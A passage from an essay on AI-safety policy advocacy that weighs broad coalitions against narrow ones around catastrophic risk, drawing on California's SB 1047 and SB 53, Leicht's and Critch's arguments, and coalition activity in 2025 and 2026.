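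The result column has a different problem, because one person or event often decided the outcome. California's legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Governor Newsom vetoed only SB 1047. An election overtook the 2026 talks. Legislative votes are a somewhat better measure of a coalition's strength, since many people cast them, but they can also mislead, as the 99–1 vote on the state-law ban did.

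### A broad alliance or a narrow one

Advocates disagree about whether safety groups should build a large alliance around many harms from AI or a smaller one around catastrophic risk. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay from around the time of GPT-4's release in 2023, is an early argument for the broad approach. It traces biased software and extinction risk to the same source, the power of a few companies to decide for everyone without oversight. People can therefore disagree about whether AI is stupid or nearly superintelligent and still want to slow research, reduce hype and increase public scrutiny.

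The essay's precedents are coalitions that held back solar geoengineering, genetically modified crops and nuclear energy. Because these coalitions all tried to stop something, they support the case for a broad alliance to block a technology, but they offer little evidence of how the members of such an alliance would write an audit law together.

Supporters of the broad approach also argue that safety groups have no choice. According to Transformer, a 2025 poll found that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues in Transformer that AI safety can't match the industry's money without allies such as workers and parents. He says the people most affected will fight the hardest. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks "we have to take side roads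 to get to the destination". But an ally that fights hard for its own issue will also be the hardest to persuade to accept a deal that sacrifices it.

Leicht, on the narrow side, told Transformer that safety could become an "omnicause" whose central concern drops out of the final law. Leicht (2024) had already argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that alliances have lasting drawbacks. Safety advocates who helped rescue the EU AI Act became associated with parts of it they hadn't written, and SAG-AFTRA's support let opponents portray SB 1047 as an attempt to protect jobs. He would have preferred to build expert government bodies first and seek binding rules later, when the dangers were easier to see. He admits that this argument is less persuasive if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly. Government bodies are also vulnerable to politics, and by 2026 he was describing the main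 American one as "embattled".

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Leicht also warned against "poisoned wins", such as another fight over a California bill or an alliance with environmentalists against data centres. His warning about state bills now looks wrong, because SB 53 and its successors supplied much of the text for the federal draft that he liked in 2026. His warning about data centres is harder to judge, because voters' anger about them helped Democrats in the midterms but hasn't yet produced a frontier safety law.

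Critics of broad alliances often borrow AI researcher Andrew Critch's idea of a "conflationary alliance", a term he introduced in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Over about ten years, Critch had asked some thirty people what they meant by "consciousness" and got 17 different answers. Most people were surprised to hear the others. They could all agree that consciousness matters because each meant something different by it, so the alliance grows "because of the confusion of meanings, not in spite of it". Its members tend to resist defining the word because a definition would divide them into factions.

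Critch worked from memory and kept few notes, so the interviews are weak evidence even about consciousness. He suggested that "safety" might be another such word but declined to argue the case. Others have since applied the idea to AI policy. It fits the 2025 superintelligence statement quite well, since the signers described what they wanted to ban in different ways.

The lack of a clear definition of "safety" does not explain the 2026 split well. ARI, Public Knowledge and the unions all understood what preemption meant but disagreed about whether the bill was worth it, and a clearer definition would not have changed what any of them stood to lose. The 2025 allies were also open about having different reasons. Partners who know they disagree can plan for it, for example by agreeing in advance which offers each may accept alone.

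Some people have tried to keep the advantages of both approaches. In early 2026, PauseAI and a new group called Pull the Plug marched together in London, with about 300 people at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI wants a pause, while Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with binding power over AI. An assembly could decide against a pause, but the groups didn't have to settle that to march together. In March, conservative groups and children's advocates launched a separate coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Separate coalitions can support the same bill in their own words.

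Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, suggests choosing proposals that reduce AI risk and "genuinely" serve another goal. Preparing for an AI-assisted attack on power or water systems, for example, would be useful even to a government that doubts the more extreme risks. The cases support this approach, because no partner has to give up its own priority to back such a proposal. But the measures most useful against catastrophe, such as the power to stop a model's release, may not serve anyone else's goal.

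The state laws of 2025 and 2026 come closest to a compromise that has worked. Their supporters were fairly diverse, but the laws dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk. The broad side can take this as evidence that unions and civil-society groups will support a narrow bill, and the narrow side can take it as evidence that the bill need not cover every issue.

A federal bill that kept state laws in force but contained nothing for workers or children would help settle the argument. If unions and children's groups lobbied hard for it, and the legislators they persuaded cast the deciding votes, the broad side would be largely right. If those groups only endorsed the bill, or opposed it until it included their own issues, safety groups would have less reason to turn down deals for their sake. The strongest evidence for the narrow side would be a broad bill that passed after losing its rules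 on frontier models, with the other allies celebrating anyway. A safety bill that passed with the support of a few technical experts, companies and moderates, while the large alliance took no part, would also support the narrow side.
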